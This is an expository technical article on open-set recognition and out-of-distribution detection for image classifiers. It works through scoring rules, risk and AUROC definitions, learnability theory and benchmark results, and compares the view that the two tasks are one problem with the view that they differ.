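# Open-set recognition and out-of-distribution detection: how the choice of loss decides what can be learned

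## The two tasks and the notation they share

Open-set recognition and out-of-distribution detection are closely related problems in machine learning. Both concern classifiers, which are programs that learn from labelled examples to assign each input, such as a photograph, to one class on a fixed list. In use, a classifier will also receive inputs that fit no class on the list. Solving either problem means detecting these inputs and leaving them unclassified.

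Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, used a collection of patients' photographs of skin conditions. The 26 most common conditions make up about 80% of cases, and hundreds of rarer ones make up the rest. The data they kept include 199 of the rarer conditions, some with only one case, which is far too little to learn a class from. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on only the 26 common conditions, and a patient sends a picture of one of the 199.

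The network must still name one of the 26. Its last layer produces one real number for each class, the logit, written $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$ for an input $x$ and $K$ classes. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

Every $p_k$ is positive and they sum to one, so with 26 classes the largest is at least 1/26, and the program reports whichever class has it. No output stands for "none of these". If the strange picture produces low logits for every class, the probabilities don't show it, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Subtracting 10 from all of them leaves every probability the same. The largest probability can also be high. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a network trained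 on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and it gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91%.

### Known classes, unknown classes and shift

A class is known if it occurs in the training labels and unknown otherwise. For the skin classifier, the 26 common conditions are known and the 199 rare ones are unknown. An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the distribution that produced the training data and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise.

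Open-set recognition (OSR) means assigning inputs from known classes to the right class and rejecting inputs from unknown classes. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describe the usual experiment, which is to train on $K$ of a dataset's $N$ classes and test on all $N$. With MNIST, a researcher might train on six of the digits and treat the other four as unknown.

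OOD detection means deciding whether an input comes from the training distribution and, in many definitions, also classifying it if it does. Experiments usually train a model on one dataset and add inputs from others at test time. For example, the ID images might come from CIFAR-10, which has small colour pictures in ten classes such as dogs and trucks, and the OOD images from SVHN, which has photographed house numbers. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) leaves the meaning of "distribution" to the application, and notes that most work takes it to mean the distribution of labels.

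Inputs can differ from the training data in two ways. Semantic shift is a change in which classes occur, as when a classifier of dogs, frogs and birds receives a raccoon. Covariate shift is a change in how inputs of the same classes look. If the skin classifier learned from ordinary camera pictures and then receives eczema photographed through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument, eczema is still one of its classes, but the image looks unlike anything in training. A new class nearly always brings new-looking inputs, as Yang and colleagues point out, but inputs can also look new when no new class is present. Researchers disagree about whether a detector should reject the dermatoscope picture.

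The two tasks have separate origins. Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, gave OSR its first formal definition, with object recognition and face verification in mind. Their complaint was about support vector machines, which in the linear case divide the input space with a plane. Everything on the "dog" side counts as a dog, however far it lies from any dog in the training data, and the raccoon may well fall on that side. They defined the task as minimising a sum of two terms, the error on training data and an "open-space risk" that penalises known labels given far from that data. They also proposed a measure of how open a problem is:

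$$\text{openness} = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2 \times |\text{training classes}|}{|\text{testing classes}| + |\text{target classes}|}}$$

The target classes are the ones the system has to identify. Training on six of the ten MNIST digits and testing on all ten gives an openness of $1 - \sqrt{12/16}$, or about 13%. Training on 26 skin conditions and testing on all 225 gives about 54%. Openness depends on the number of classes and not on how alike they are, so it is a poor guide to how hard the unknown classes are to detect.

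OOD detection began with the classifier's own probabilities. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2017) used the probability of a trained network's predicted class for two tasks, detecting inputs the network will misclassify and detecting inputs from a different distribution than its training data. This probability became the baseline for later methods.

### Near and far

Researchers divide OOD inputs into near and far. For the skin classifier, Roy and colleagues count images of unseen skin conditions as near OOD, and images that show no skin or are too poor to read as far OOD. Near OOD inputs are harder to detect because they differ from the training images only in the disease.

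The widely used benchmark *OpenOOD* (2022) classifies OOD data as near if they have only a semantic shift and far if they also have an obvious covariate shift. With CIFAR-10 as the ID set, the near-OOD data come from TinyImageNet and CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 other classes. A wolf, which resembles CIFAR-10's dogs, would be a near-OOD example. House numbers from SVHN are far-OOD. Images of known classes can easily end up in the OOD data, and *OpenOOD* had to remove 1,207 TinyImageNet images because they belonged to CIFAR-10 classes.

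Other papers draw the line between near and far OOD differently. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) describes far OOD as different in both labels and style, and near OOD as similar in both. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) measures distances with CLIP, a model trained jointly on images and text, and clusters the datasets into near, mid and far. This makes SVHN mid for CIFAR-10 but far for TinyImageNet. For ImageNet, which has a very wide range of classes, *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) splits the data by how difficult detection is, so detectors do worse on near OOD by definition. A result on near OOD is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which datasets were used.

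### A score and a threshold

Most detectors have a score $s(x)$, which is higher for inputs that seem more familiar, and a threshold $\tau$. If $s(x) > \tau$, the system outputs the most likely known class, and otherwise it outputs "unknown". Bendale and Boult (2014) wrote the rule in this form for OSR in *Towards Open World Recognition*, with the label 0 for unknown.

Three scores recur, and all of them need only the logits of an ordinary trained classifier:

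$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_k p_k(x), \qquad s_{\text{logit}}(x) = \max_k f_k(x), \qquad s_{\text{energy}}(x) = \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k(x)}$$

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) proposed the maximum logit. The third score comes from *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020), which defines the energy of an input as $E(x) = -T \log \sum_k e^{f_k(x)/T}$, where $T$ is a scaling constant. The formula above sets $T$ to 1 and flips the sign, so that familiar inputs score high. The sign varies between papers. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation on plant diseases, uses $E(x)$ itself, so unfamiliar inputs score high.

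Suppose a classifier with three classes outputs the logits (4, 1, 0). Their exponentials are about 54.60, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 58.32. The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is 54.60/58.32, or 0.936. The maximum logit is 4, and the negative energy is the natural logarithm of 58.32, or 4.066.

| Logits | Maximum softmax probability | Maximum logit | Negative energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 0) | 0.936 | 4 | 4.066 |
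| (1, −2, −3) | 0.936 | 1 | 1.066 |
| (4, 4, 0) | 0.495 | 4 | 4.702 |

The second row lowers every logit by 3, which leaves the MSP unchanged but lowers the other two scores by 3. If unfamiliar images tend to produce low logits overall, the MSP does not reflect this. Liu and colleagues show that the logarithm of the MSP equals the maximum logit minus the negative energy. In the first row, that is 4 − 4.066 = −0.066, the logarithm of 0.936. In their example, a CIFAR-10 image and an SVHN image received softmax probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but negative energies of 11.19 and 7.11. One pair of images is weak evidence, but the difference also appears in averages over six OOD datasets. With thresholds set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images, MSP accepted 51% of OOD images and energy accepted 33%.

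In the third row two classes tie. This happens when the list includes similar classes, such as two breeds of terrier, and an ordinary terrier could be either. The MSP falls by almost half although nothing about the picture is unfamiliar, while the other scores hold steady or rise. Hendrycks and colleagues argued that this makes MSP a bad fit for datasets with hundreds of similar classes. On CIFAR-10 they found almost no difference between MSP and the maximum logit. With Places365, a set of scene photographs in 365 classes, as the ID data, switching from MSP to the maximum logit cut the average share of OOD inputs that passed the 95% threshold from 53% to 37%. Much of that gain came from computer-generated blobs, where the share fell from 59% to 6%. On photographs of scenes from classes outside the 365, the most realistic of their tests, the maximum logit did no better than MSP, with 89% of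 inputs passing compared with 88% for MSP.

None of this is peculiar to OOD detection. *Open-Set Recognition* (2021) applied the maximum logit to OSR and found it competitive with specialised methods.

### Risk, the unknown share and AUROC

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) sets up the notation that most of the theory uses. The known classes have the labels 1 to $K$. All OOD inputs share one extra label, $K+1$, meaning "unknown", because the system isn't expected to tell unknown classes apart. A hypothesis $h$ is a rule that assigns one of these $K+1$ labels to each input.

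Test inputs come from a mixture. A share $1-\alpha$ is ID and a share $\alpha$, the unknown share, is OOD. The training data are all ID, so they carry no information about $\alpha$ or about what the OOD inputs look like. Let $\ell(h(x), y)$ be the penalty for answering $h(x)$ when the truth is $y$, with zero penalty for a correct answer; the simplest choice charges 1 for any mistake. Then

$$R^{\text{in}}(h) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\,[\ell(h(x), y)], \qquad R^{\text{out}}(h) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{OOD}}\,[\ell(h(x), K+1)]$$

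$$R^{\alpha}(h) = (1-\alpha)\,R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha\,R^{\text{out}}(h)$$

The first is the ID risk, the average penalty on in-distribution inputs. Rejecting a known input by mistake counts here, as does confusing two known classes. The second, the OOD risk, is the average penalty on out-of-distribution inputs, where the only correct answer is "unknown". Their weighted sum is the α-risk. (Fang and colleagues write $\pi^{\text{out}}$ for the share in the test mixture and keep $\alpha$ for the weight in the sum; when the two are equal, the α-risk is the expected penalty on the test mixture.)

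The value of $\alpha$ can determine which of two classifiers is better, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose skin classifier A has an ID risk of 0.10 and never rejects a picture, so its OOD risk is 1. Classifier B rejects doubtful pictures and has an ID risk of 0.15 and an OOD risk of 0.30. If 20% of patients have a rare condition, B is better, with an α-risk of 0.18 against A's 0.28. If only 2% do, A is better, with about 0.12 against B's 0.15. The two α-risks are equal when just under 7% of patients have a rare condition, and the developer cannot determine from the training set whether the clinic's share is above or below that.

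The other common measure, AUROC, needs neither $\alpha$ nor a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly drawn ID input scores above a randomly drawn OOD input, with a tie counting one half. The name stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of ID inputs accepted against the share of OOD inputs accepted as the threshold moves. Theory papers usually call the measure AUC. If three ID inputs score 5, 4 and 2, and two OOD inputs score 3 and 2, the ID input scores higher in four of the six pairs, ties in one and scores lower in one, so the AUROC is 4.5/6, or 75%. AUROC is 50% for random scores and 100% for perfect separation.

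AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. The digit classifier gave the noise images 91% probability, but Hendrycks and Gimpel still measured an AUROC of 90% for MSP on them, because real digits usually received a higher probability. One detector can also have the higher AUROC while another does better at a particular threshold. When Liu and colleagues used SVHN as the OOD data, energy let through fewer OOD images than MSP at the 95% threshold (36% against 48%) but had the lower AUROC (91.0% against 91.9%). AUROC also ignores whether the accepted inputs are then classified correctly, which is one of several reasons why its value as a measure of open-set behaviour is disputed.

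### What it means to learn

Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning is the standard mathematical account of when a machine can learn from examples. A learner receives $n$ labelled examples, drawn independently from an unknown distribution, and must pick a rule from a fixed collection $\mathcal{H}$. Because the sample is finite and may be unrepresentative, the learner cannot be certain of finding the best rule in $\mathcal{H}$. PAC learning therefore requires only that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ ("probably"), the risk of the chosen rule is within $\varepsilon$ of the best in $\mathcal{H}$ ("approximately correct"). The collection is PAC learnable if some algorithm achieves this for every $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ above zero, given enough examples, where "enough" may depend on $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ but not on the distribution. For a collection of 1,000 rules, with penalties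 between 0 and 1 and with $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both at 0.05, a textbook bound guarantees that about 8,500 examples suffice for any distribution. The guarantee holds only if the examples come from the same distribution on which the rule will be tested, a condition that matters a great deal for unknown classes.

Most collections of interest contain infinitely many rules, so counting them does not help. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures how flexible a collection of yes-or-no rules is. It is the largest number of points that can be placed so that the rules produce every possible pattern of answers on them. Rules of the form "yes if the number exceeds $\tau$" have VC dimension 1, because a single point can get either answer, but no such rule gives yes for the smaller of two numbers and no for the larger. Straight lines that divide a plane have dimension 3, because they can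 separate the corners of a triangle in all eight ways but cannot separate any four points in all sixteen. A collection of yes-or-no rules is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, and the number of examples needed grows in proportion to that dimension. Detectors that use the same fixed score and differ only in their threshold are rules of the first kind, so they have VC dimension 1. Given labelled samples of both ID and OOD inputs, choosing the threshold would be one of the easiest learning problems.

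In OSR and OOD detection the learner has no such samples. Fang and colleagues adapt the PAC definition by letting the algorithm $A$ see only a sample $S$ of $n$ ID examples while still judging it on both kinds of input:

$$\mathbb{E}_{S}\Big[R^{\alpha}(A(S)) - \inf_{h \in \mathcal{H}} R^{\alpha}(h)\Big] \le \epsilon(n) \quad \text{for every } \alpha \in [0,1], \qquad \epsilon(n) \to 0$$

The bracket holds the gap between the algorithm's α-risk and the lowest α-risk achievable in $\mathcal{H}$. The task is learnable if the average gap shrinks to zero as the sample grows, at a single rate $\epsilon(n)$ that holds for every pair of ID and OOD distributions under consideration. The definition covers all values of $\alpha$ at once because the learner cannot find out the true one. If no OOD inputs occurred, the definition would reduce to ordinary PAC learning. A parallel definition replaces the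 α-risk with AUROC and requires the shortfall from the best available AUROC to vanish. Ordinary PAC learning can allow every distribution, but whether this task is learnable depends on which pairs of distributions are allowed, and it is not learnable when all pairs are.

### Two meanings of "loss"

The word "loss" has two meanings in this literature. The penalty $\ell$ above belongs to the criterion, the quantity (the α-risk or AUROC) used to judge the finished system. The training loss is the function that an algorithm minimises on its training data. For classifiers it is usually cross-entropy, $-\log p_y(x)$, where $y$ is the true class. For the logits (4, 1, 0) with the first class correct, the cross-entropy is 0.066, while the mistake-counting penalty is zero. More importantly, one can compute cross-entropy from ID examples alone, but the α-risk and AUROC involve OOD inputs that the learner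 never sees.

The score is a third choice, separate from the loss and the metric. One network, trained once with cross-entropy, can provide MSP, the maximum logit and energy, and AUROC can then be used to rank the three scores. Energy can also be part of the loss. Liu and colleagues first used it as a score for networks already trained, then added an energy term to the training loss that penalised high energy on ID images and low energy on a large auxiliary collection of outside images.

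Changing the training loss produces a different and perhaps better network, but the α-risk used to judge it remains the same function. A theorem that no algorithm can bring the α-risk close to its best value using only ID data applies whichever training loss the algorithm minimises.

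## The view that the two tasks are one problem

Some researchers regard OSR and OOD detection as a single problem that two communities have studied separately. They argue that formal definitions of the two tasks coincide, and that methods from either field tend to do well on both fields' tests. The mathematical argument holds under one clear assumption about the OOD inputs. The empirical evidence is more mixed than is usually reported.

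### One definition under two names

*Learning Bounds for Open-Set Learning* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2021) defines open-set learning as OSR with one extra label for all unknown classes, learned from examples of known classes only. Three years later, Fang and colleagues defined OOD detection for their work on learnability, and each part of that definition matches a part of the earlier one.

| | Open-set learning, 2021 | OOD detection, 2024 |
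|---|---|---|
| Training examples | Labelled inputs from known classes | Labelled inputs from the ID distribution |
| Inputs to reject | Inputs from unknown classes | Inputs from the OOD distribution, with labels outside the known list |
| Label for all of these | $C+1$, for $C$ known classes | $K+1$, for $K$ known classes |
| Criterion | $(1-\alpha)$ × risk on known classes + $\alpha$ × risk on unknown classes | $(1-\alpha)$ × ID risk + $\alpha$ × OOD risk |

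The skin classifier has 26 common conditions as its known classes. The 199 rare conditions are unknown classes in the 2021 version, and pictures of them make up the OOD distribution in the 2024 version. They get label 27 in both versions. A given classifier has the same α-risk and the same AUROC either way, so a proof that no algorithm can solve one of these tasks also applies to the other.

The two formulations match partly because Zhen Fang, Jie Lu and Feng Liu co-wrote both papers, and the 2024 paper cites the 2021 one for the extra label that both use. But the 2024 paper takes its statement of the problem from the survey by Yang and colleagues, so the formulation is not only the work of these three authors.

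The papers define learning differently. Fang and colleagues (2021) let the number of examples needed depend on the distribution, and they allow the algorithm to miss the best α-risk by a small margin chosen in advance. Fang and colleagues (2024) require a single rate of improvement that holds for every allowed distribution. An algorithm that needs a thousand examples for one pair of distributions, a million for another, and so on without limit could satisfy the 2021 definition, but it fails the 2024 one. This is one reason the 2021 paper can prove that learning is possible under its assumptions while the 2024 paper proves several impossibility theorems. A theorem carries over from OSR to OOD detection only with its definition of learning and its assumptions about the distributions.

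### What the identity assumes

The two definitions coincide because, under both, the system should reject only inputs whose labels are outside the known list. Eczema photographed through a dermatoscope has a known label, so it can't count as OOD under the 2024 definition, even if every training picture came from an ordinary camera. If a developer wants the system to reject that picture, the two tasks are no longer the same, because OSR penalises the system for rejecting it, while a task of detecting any change in distribution would penalise the system for accepting it.

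Treating the two tasks as one problem also assumes that OOD detection includes classifying the ID inputs. *Unified Classification and Rejection* (Cheng, Zhang and Liu, 2023) instead describes OOD detection as mainly a yes-or-no decision, and hence as a sub-task of OSR. This difference is smaller, because an OSR system becomes a yes-or-no detector if one ignores which known class it predicts, and a detector based on logits already includes a classifier.

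The identity also does not apply to every definition of OSR. The original definition, which Scheirer and colleagues gave in 2013, adds an open-space risk to the error on training data, and this sum is not the α-risk.

Surveys by Yang and colleagues and by Salehi and colleagues group the tasks more loosely, alongside anomaly detection and novelty detection. Yang and colleagues call the whole family "generalized OOD detection", and in their scheme OOD detection with only one known class becomes one-class novelty detection. They therefore place OSR under generalized OOD detection, whereas Cheng and colleagues place OOD detection under OSR. This disagreement is mostly about names. Experiments are still needed to determine whether a method developed for one task works on the other.

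### The same methods on both sets of tests

Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, ran methods from each field on the standard tests of both. They trained ResNet-18, a small image network, with cross-entropy, with ARPL+CS (an OSR method that learns points far from the features of every known class), and with Outlier Exposure (an OOD method that adds real outlier images to the training data). They tested each network with up to a dozen scores, including MSP, the maximum logit and energy, and averaged results over five runs.

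The OOD detection tests used the ten CIFAR-10 classes as the known classes and took OOD images from six other datasets, including SVHN, Places365 and a collection of textures. The OSR tests split CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet into known and unknown classes. Two further tests used four CIFAR-10 classes for training and 10 or 50 CIFAR-100 classes as the unknowns. The table gives the average AUROC, in percent, for some of the combinations.

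| Training | Score | OOD detection | OSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | MSP | 93.41 | 88.90 |
| Cross-entropy | Maximum logit | 94.38 | 90.32 |
| Cross-entropy | Energy | 94.53 | 90.34 |
| Cross-entropy | GODIN | 97.21 | 86.21 |
| ARPL+CS | Maximum logit | 95.05 | 92.30 |
| Outlier Exposure | Maximum logit | 98.58 | 93.63 |
| Outlier Exposure | GradNorm | 99.38 | 88.73 |

Much of this evidence supports treating the two tasks as one problem. With cross-entropy training, the maximum logit and energy scores beat MSP on both tasks. When the maximum logit was the score, ARPL+CS, which was designed for OSR, also improved OOD detection, and Outlier Exposure, which was designed for OOD detection, also improved average OSR performance.

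Wang and colleagues suggest that the maximum logit and energy work well because they depend on the magnitude of the features, the numbers that the network computes just before its last layer. Each logit is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, so if an unfamiliar image produces features half as large, the logits also shrink by about half. Logits of (20, 5, 0) might become (10, 2.5, 0), which halves the maximum logit but leaves MSP above 0.999. When Wang and colleagues projected the features onto a plane, known images had larger magnitudes than both the OOD images and the images of unknown classes. If this holds widely, feature magnitude can be used for both tasks.

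They also report a "strong correlation" between performance on the two tasks. Their main results cover 34 combinations of training method and score, and the Pearson correlation between average performance on the two tasks works out at 0.55 (1 is a perfect straight-line relation and 0 is none). It is 0.91 within the cross-entropy networks, 0.97 within the ARPL+CS networks and −0.06 within the Outlier Exposure networks. A score called SEM distorts these figures, because its OSR average is below the 50% expected from random guessing in all three groups. Without SEM, the correlation is 0.66 overall and 0.83, 0.97 and 0.39 within the three groups respectively. Many of the combinations are variants of one another, so there are far fewer than 34 independent methods.

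Wang and colleagues caption one chart as OSR performance against OOD detection performance, but its horizontal axis is accuracy on the known classes, so it isn't further evidence that the two tasks are one problem. It shows that as accuracy rose, OOD detection improved on small datasets and got worse on large ones.

The correlation within the Outlier Exposure networks is weak partly because many of their scores are near 98.5% on OOD detection, which leaves little variation to correlate. Some changes also affect one task much more than the other. ReAct, which caps unusually large activations inside the network, lowered the maximum logit's OOD average on these networks from 98.58% to 86.89%, but its OSR average only from 93.63% to 93.00%. GODIN was the best score for OOD detection on the cross-entropy networks but did worse than MSP on OSR.

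The clearest example is Mixup, a training technique that blends pairs of images and their labels. Adding it to cross-entropy training lowered the OOD average from 94.38% to 86.57% for the maximum logit and from 94.53% to 83.48% for energy. The OSR averages rose slightly, to 90.65% and 90.59%. Wang and colleagues conclude that ignoring magnitude in training, as Mixup does, harms both tasks, but in their results for these two scores, only OOD detection got worse.

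Changing the outlier images had a similar effect. The Outlier Exposure results in the table come from networks trained with 300,000 random images. When Wang and colleagues instead used YFCC-15M, a large photo collection, the maximum logit's OOD average was 97.55%, still above cross-entropy's 94.38%. But its OSR average was 88.63%, below cross-entropy's 90.32%, so choosing the training method by its OOD results would have made OSR worse.

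Activations inside the network help to explain these differences. Wang and colleagues trained a network on four CIFAR-10 classes and recorded the largest activation after each of its four main blocks. Images from the other six classes produced nearly the same early activations as known images and differed only in later blocks. House numbers from SVHN already differed in the early blocks, which respond to edges and textures. An OOD test with images from another dataset therefore includes low-level differences that are mostly missing when the unknown classes come from the same dataset, and a method can exploit them without getting any better at recognising new classes.

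### Testing the two kinds of shift separately

To separate these effects, Wang and colleagues built a larger benchmark. For semantic shift, they trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K and took unknown classes from a larger version of ImageNet. They added datasets of bird species, cars and aircraft, each divided into known and unknown classes. Every dataset had an easy and a hard set of unknown classes. For the birds, the difficulty depended on how closely the visual attributes of the unknown species resembled those of the known species. For covariate shift, they used ImageNet-C, which has blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted photographs of known classes, ImageNet-R, which has artistic renditions of them, and Waterbirds, which places known birds on new backgrounds.

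The next table gives the AUROC of the maximum logit with ResNet-50, a larger network. The last column is the mean over the eight semantic-shift tests.

| Training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | New ImageNet classes, easy | New ImageNet classes, hard | All new classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 67.92 | 86.71 | 80.28 | 75.05 | 84.05 |
| ARPL+CS | 63.94 | 82.77 | 79.92 | 74.60 | 82.08 |
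| Outlier Exposure, Places images | 61.77 | 80.53 | 82.42 | 75.58 | 81.03 |
| Outlier Exposure, YFCC-15M images | 64.12 | 82.01 | 79.37 | 72.55 | 74.20 |

(The last two means come from the individual test results. Wang and colleagues print 80.81 and 71.12, which do not match those results.)

Outlier Exposure, the best training method on the small benchmarks, did worse than plain cross-entropy on both kinds of shift in the large datasets, except on the new ImageNet classes when its outlier images came from Places, a collection of scenes. Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to the choice of outlier images. On small and large datasets alike, detection got worse the farther these images lay from the test images in the network's feature space. The success of Outlier Exposure on both small benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that the tasks are the same, because the 300,000 random images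 it used may just have resembled the test images in both.

Scores that respond to feature magnitude did better, but mainly on covariate shift. With cross-entropy training, switching from MSP to the maximum logit raised the average AUROC on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R from 72.58% to 77.32%, and energy reached 77.55%. On new ImageNet and bird classes, the three scores barely differed, with 80.68% for MSP, 80.74% for the maximum logit and 80.65% for energy. MSP and the maximum logit also differed little on Waterbirds, even though its shift is covariate. Wang and colleagues recommend magnitude-aware scores for both tasks. Their large-scale results support this as a safe default, since the maximum logit did no worse than MSP on average, but don't show that magnitude helps to recognise new classes.

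The paper's cross-evaluation is the best empirical argument here for treating the tasks as one. With their benchmark, however, Wang and colleagues propose a division in which OSR is about semantic shift and OOD detection should cover the covariate shift that OSR leaves out. They say a classifier should ideally recognise known classes despite covariate shift, and should also detect the shift because performance tends to degrade under it. The formal identity no longer holds for OOD detection under this division, because the inputs to be detected have known labels.

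### One classifier with an extra output

If the two tasks are one problem, a single classifier with $K+1$ outputs should be able to handle both. The one-versus-all framework of Cheng and colleagues is one attempt to build such a classifier without any OOD training data. It is now mainly of historical interest, since its comparisons end with methods from 2023, but it implements the shared definition in a working system.

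The network learns $K$ yes-or-no questions, such as "is this eczema or not?", and uses the other known classes as the negative examples. For each class $i$, the sigmoid function turns a logit $g_i$ into a probability:

$$b_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-g_i}}$$

These probabilities need not sum to one, and all of them can be low. To combine them, Cheng and colleagues use Dempster–Shafer theory, a method for merging separate pieces of evidence. The evidence for class $i$ is the product of a "yes" for that class and a "no" for every other, $b_i \prod_{j \ne i}(1-b_j)$. The evidence for an unknown class is "no" to every question, $\prod_j (1-b_j)$. Dividing each product by the sum of all of them, and using the fact that $b_i/(1-b_i) = e^{g_i}$, gives

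$$p_i = \frac{e^{g_i}}{1+\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{g_j}}, \qquad p_{\text{unknown}} = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{g_j}}$$

This is softmax with an extra class whose logit is always zero. For the logits (4, 1, 0), the first class gets a probability of 0.920 and "unknown" gets 0.017. For (1, −2, −3), the first class gets 0.696 and "unknown" 0.256. Ordinary softmax gives the first class 0.936 in both cases.

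The system rejects an input as OOD when $p_{\text{unknown}}$ is at least as large as every $p_i$. This happens exactly when no logit is above zero, so the rule is a threshold of zero on the maximum logit. For a given set of logits, ranking inputs by $p_{\text{unknown}}$ is equivalent to ranking them by energy, because the sum in the denominator is the exponential of the negative energy. A further threshold rejects inputs that the system would probably misclassify.

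The main change is therefore in the training. In one-versus-all training, a logit of zero is the boundary between yes and no, whereas zero has no special meaning under ordinary cross-entropy, because adding 10 to every logit leaves that loss unchanged. Cheng and colleagues also give each class a prototype, a learned point in the feature space, and a logit is positive only if the input lies within a learned distance of the prototype. An input that is far from every prototype counts as unknown. However, an unknown input such as a raccoon may still land near a prototype, since the only negative examples in training come from other known classes. The final version mixes the one-versus-all loss with a cross-entropy loss on the combined probabilities, because one-versus-all training can reduce accuracy when there are many classes.

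With CIFAR-10 as the known classes and ResNet-18 as the network, this version had an average AUROC of 94.71% over six OOD datasets. On an ordinary network, MSP reached 91.63%, energy 92.24%, and the best competing method, which uses nearest neighbours, 94.39%. Accuracy on the known classes barely changed (95.06% against 94.98%). On CIFAR-100, it scored 81.49%, lower than the 82.96% of ASH-S, which modifies the activations of an ordinary network. The gap was wider with a larger network (80.45% against 85.22%).

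On 500 ImageNet classes, results also varied with the type of network. Training new prototypes on a vision transformer with the one-versus-all loss alone gave 91.20%, compared with 89.92% for the best score on an ordinary classifier. With ResNet-50, the energy score on an ordinary network did better, at 88.00% compared with 86.81% for one-versus-all training.

All the OOD images in these experiments came from other datasets. Cheng and colleagues presented their system as a solution to OSR, but they tested it in a way that Wang and colleagues found can raise a method's score without any improvement on new classes from the same dataset.

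## The view that unknown classes and shifted data are different problems

Researchers who regard open-set recognition and the detection of distribution shift as different problems point to inputs whose correct label depends on the task. Suppose a classifier trained on photographs of dogs, cats and trucks receives a pencil drawing of a dog. In open-set recognition the correct label is "dog", because dog is a known class. A detector of distribution shift should label the drawing "OOD", because the training distribution contains no drawings.

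If every mistake costs 1, the two tasks score the drawing as follows.

| Answer to the drawing | Penalty in open-set recognition | Penalty in shift detection |
|---|---|---|
| "Dog" | 0 | 1 |
| "Unknown" or "OOD" | 1 | 0 |

A system that answers "dog" for a share $q$ of such drawings receives an average penalty of $1-q$ in the first task and $q$ in the second. The two penalties always sum to 1, so improving on one task worsens the other by the same amount, and no single table of penalties can serve both. The conflict disappears if the system gives two answers, a class and a separate warning that the picture looks unusual. Each answer then has its own true label and its own criterion, so there are two problems.

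The shared definition with $K+1$ labels avoids the conflict by excluding the drawing. Like the dermatoscope picture of eczema, a drawn dog cannot be OOD under the definition of Fang and colleagues. It cannot be ID either, because ID test inputs come from the same distribution as the training examples, which are all photographs. The drawing therefore contributes to neither term of the α-risk, and a classifier could label every drawn dog a truck without changing its score. Widening the ID distribution to include drawings would require including them in the training sample too.

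### Benchmarks that accept shifted images and benchmarks that reject them

Some papers do count the drawing as OOD. *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Calibration of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) counts any data from a test distribution that differs from the training distribution. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) treats corrupted photographs of known classes as inputs a detector should flag. Bahavan, Seneviratne and Halgamuge (2025), who propose the OSR method *SpHOR*, write that OSR and OOD detection "address different challenges". In their account, OOD detection is mainly about covariate shift, such as a known lesion in a different kind of medical scan, and OSR is about new classes, such as a sixth type of skin cancer shown to a classifier trained on five.

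Most researchers do not use the term OOD detection to mean detecting covariate shift. Yang and colleagues call detecting it controversial, because models should normally generalise to it, but they allow exceptions. A medical classifier, a privacy-sensitive system or a game-playing program may be designed to act only on inputs exactly like its training data, and it should reject anything else. On this view, a photo-sorting app should accept a drawing of a dog, while a cautious hospital might want its skin classifier to reject eczema photographed through a dermatoscope.

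*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) objected that benchmarks either left out shifted images of known classes or counted them as OOD, which contradicts the aim of generalising beyond the training data. It proposed a test in which the system must accept these images and still reject new classes. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) built a large version of this test. It added corrupted images from ImageNet-C, artistic renditions from ImageNet-R and newly collected photographs from ImageNet-V2 to the ordinary ImageNet test photographs, all labelled ID. The OOD images stayed the same.

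The AUROC can depend on whether the test counts the drawn dog as ID or OOD. Suppose two photographs of dogs score 5 and 4, a photograph of a raccoon scores 3, and the drawn dog scores 2. The AUROC is 100% if the test leaves out the drawing or counts it as OOD. If the test counts it as ID, one of the three pairs of ID and OOD images is in the wrong order, and the AUROC falls to 67%.

Real detectors show the same pattern. The next table gives AUROC (in percent) on near OOD for a ResNet-50 whose known classes are ImageNet's 1,000. GradNorm uses the size of the network's gradients, SHE compares an image's features with stored class averages, and MOS trains the classifier with its classes arranged in groups.

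| Method | Ordinary known-class images only | Shifted known-class images added |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.02 | 60.79 |
| GradNorm | 72.96 | 62.70 |
| SHE | 73.78 | 61.21 |
| MOS | 72.85 | 66.17 |

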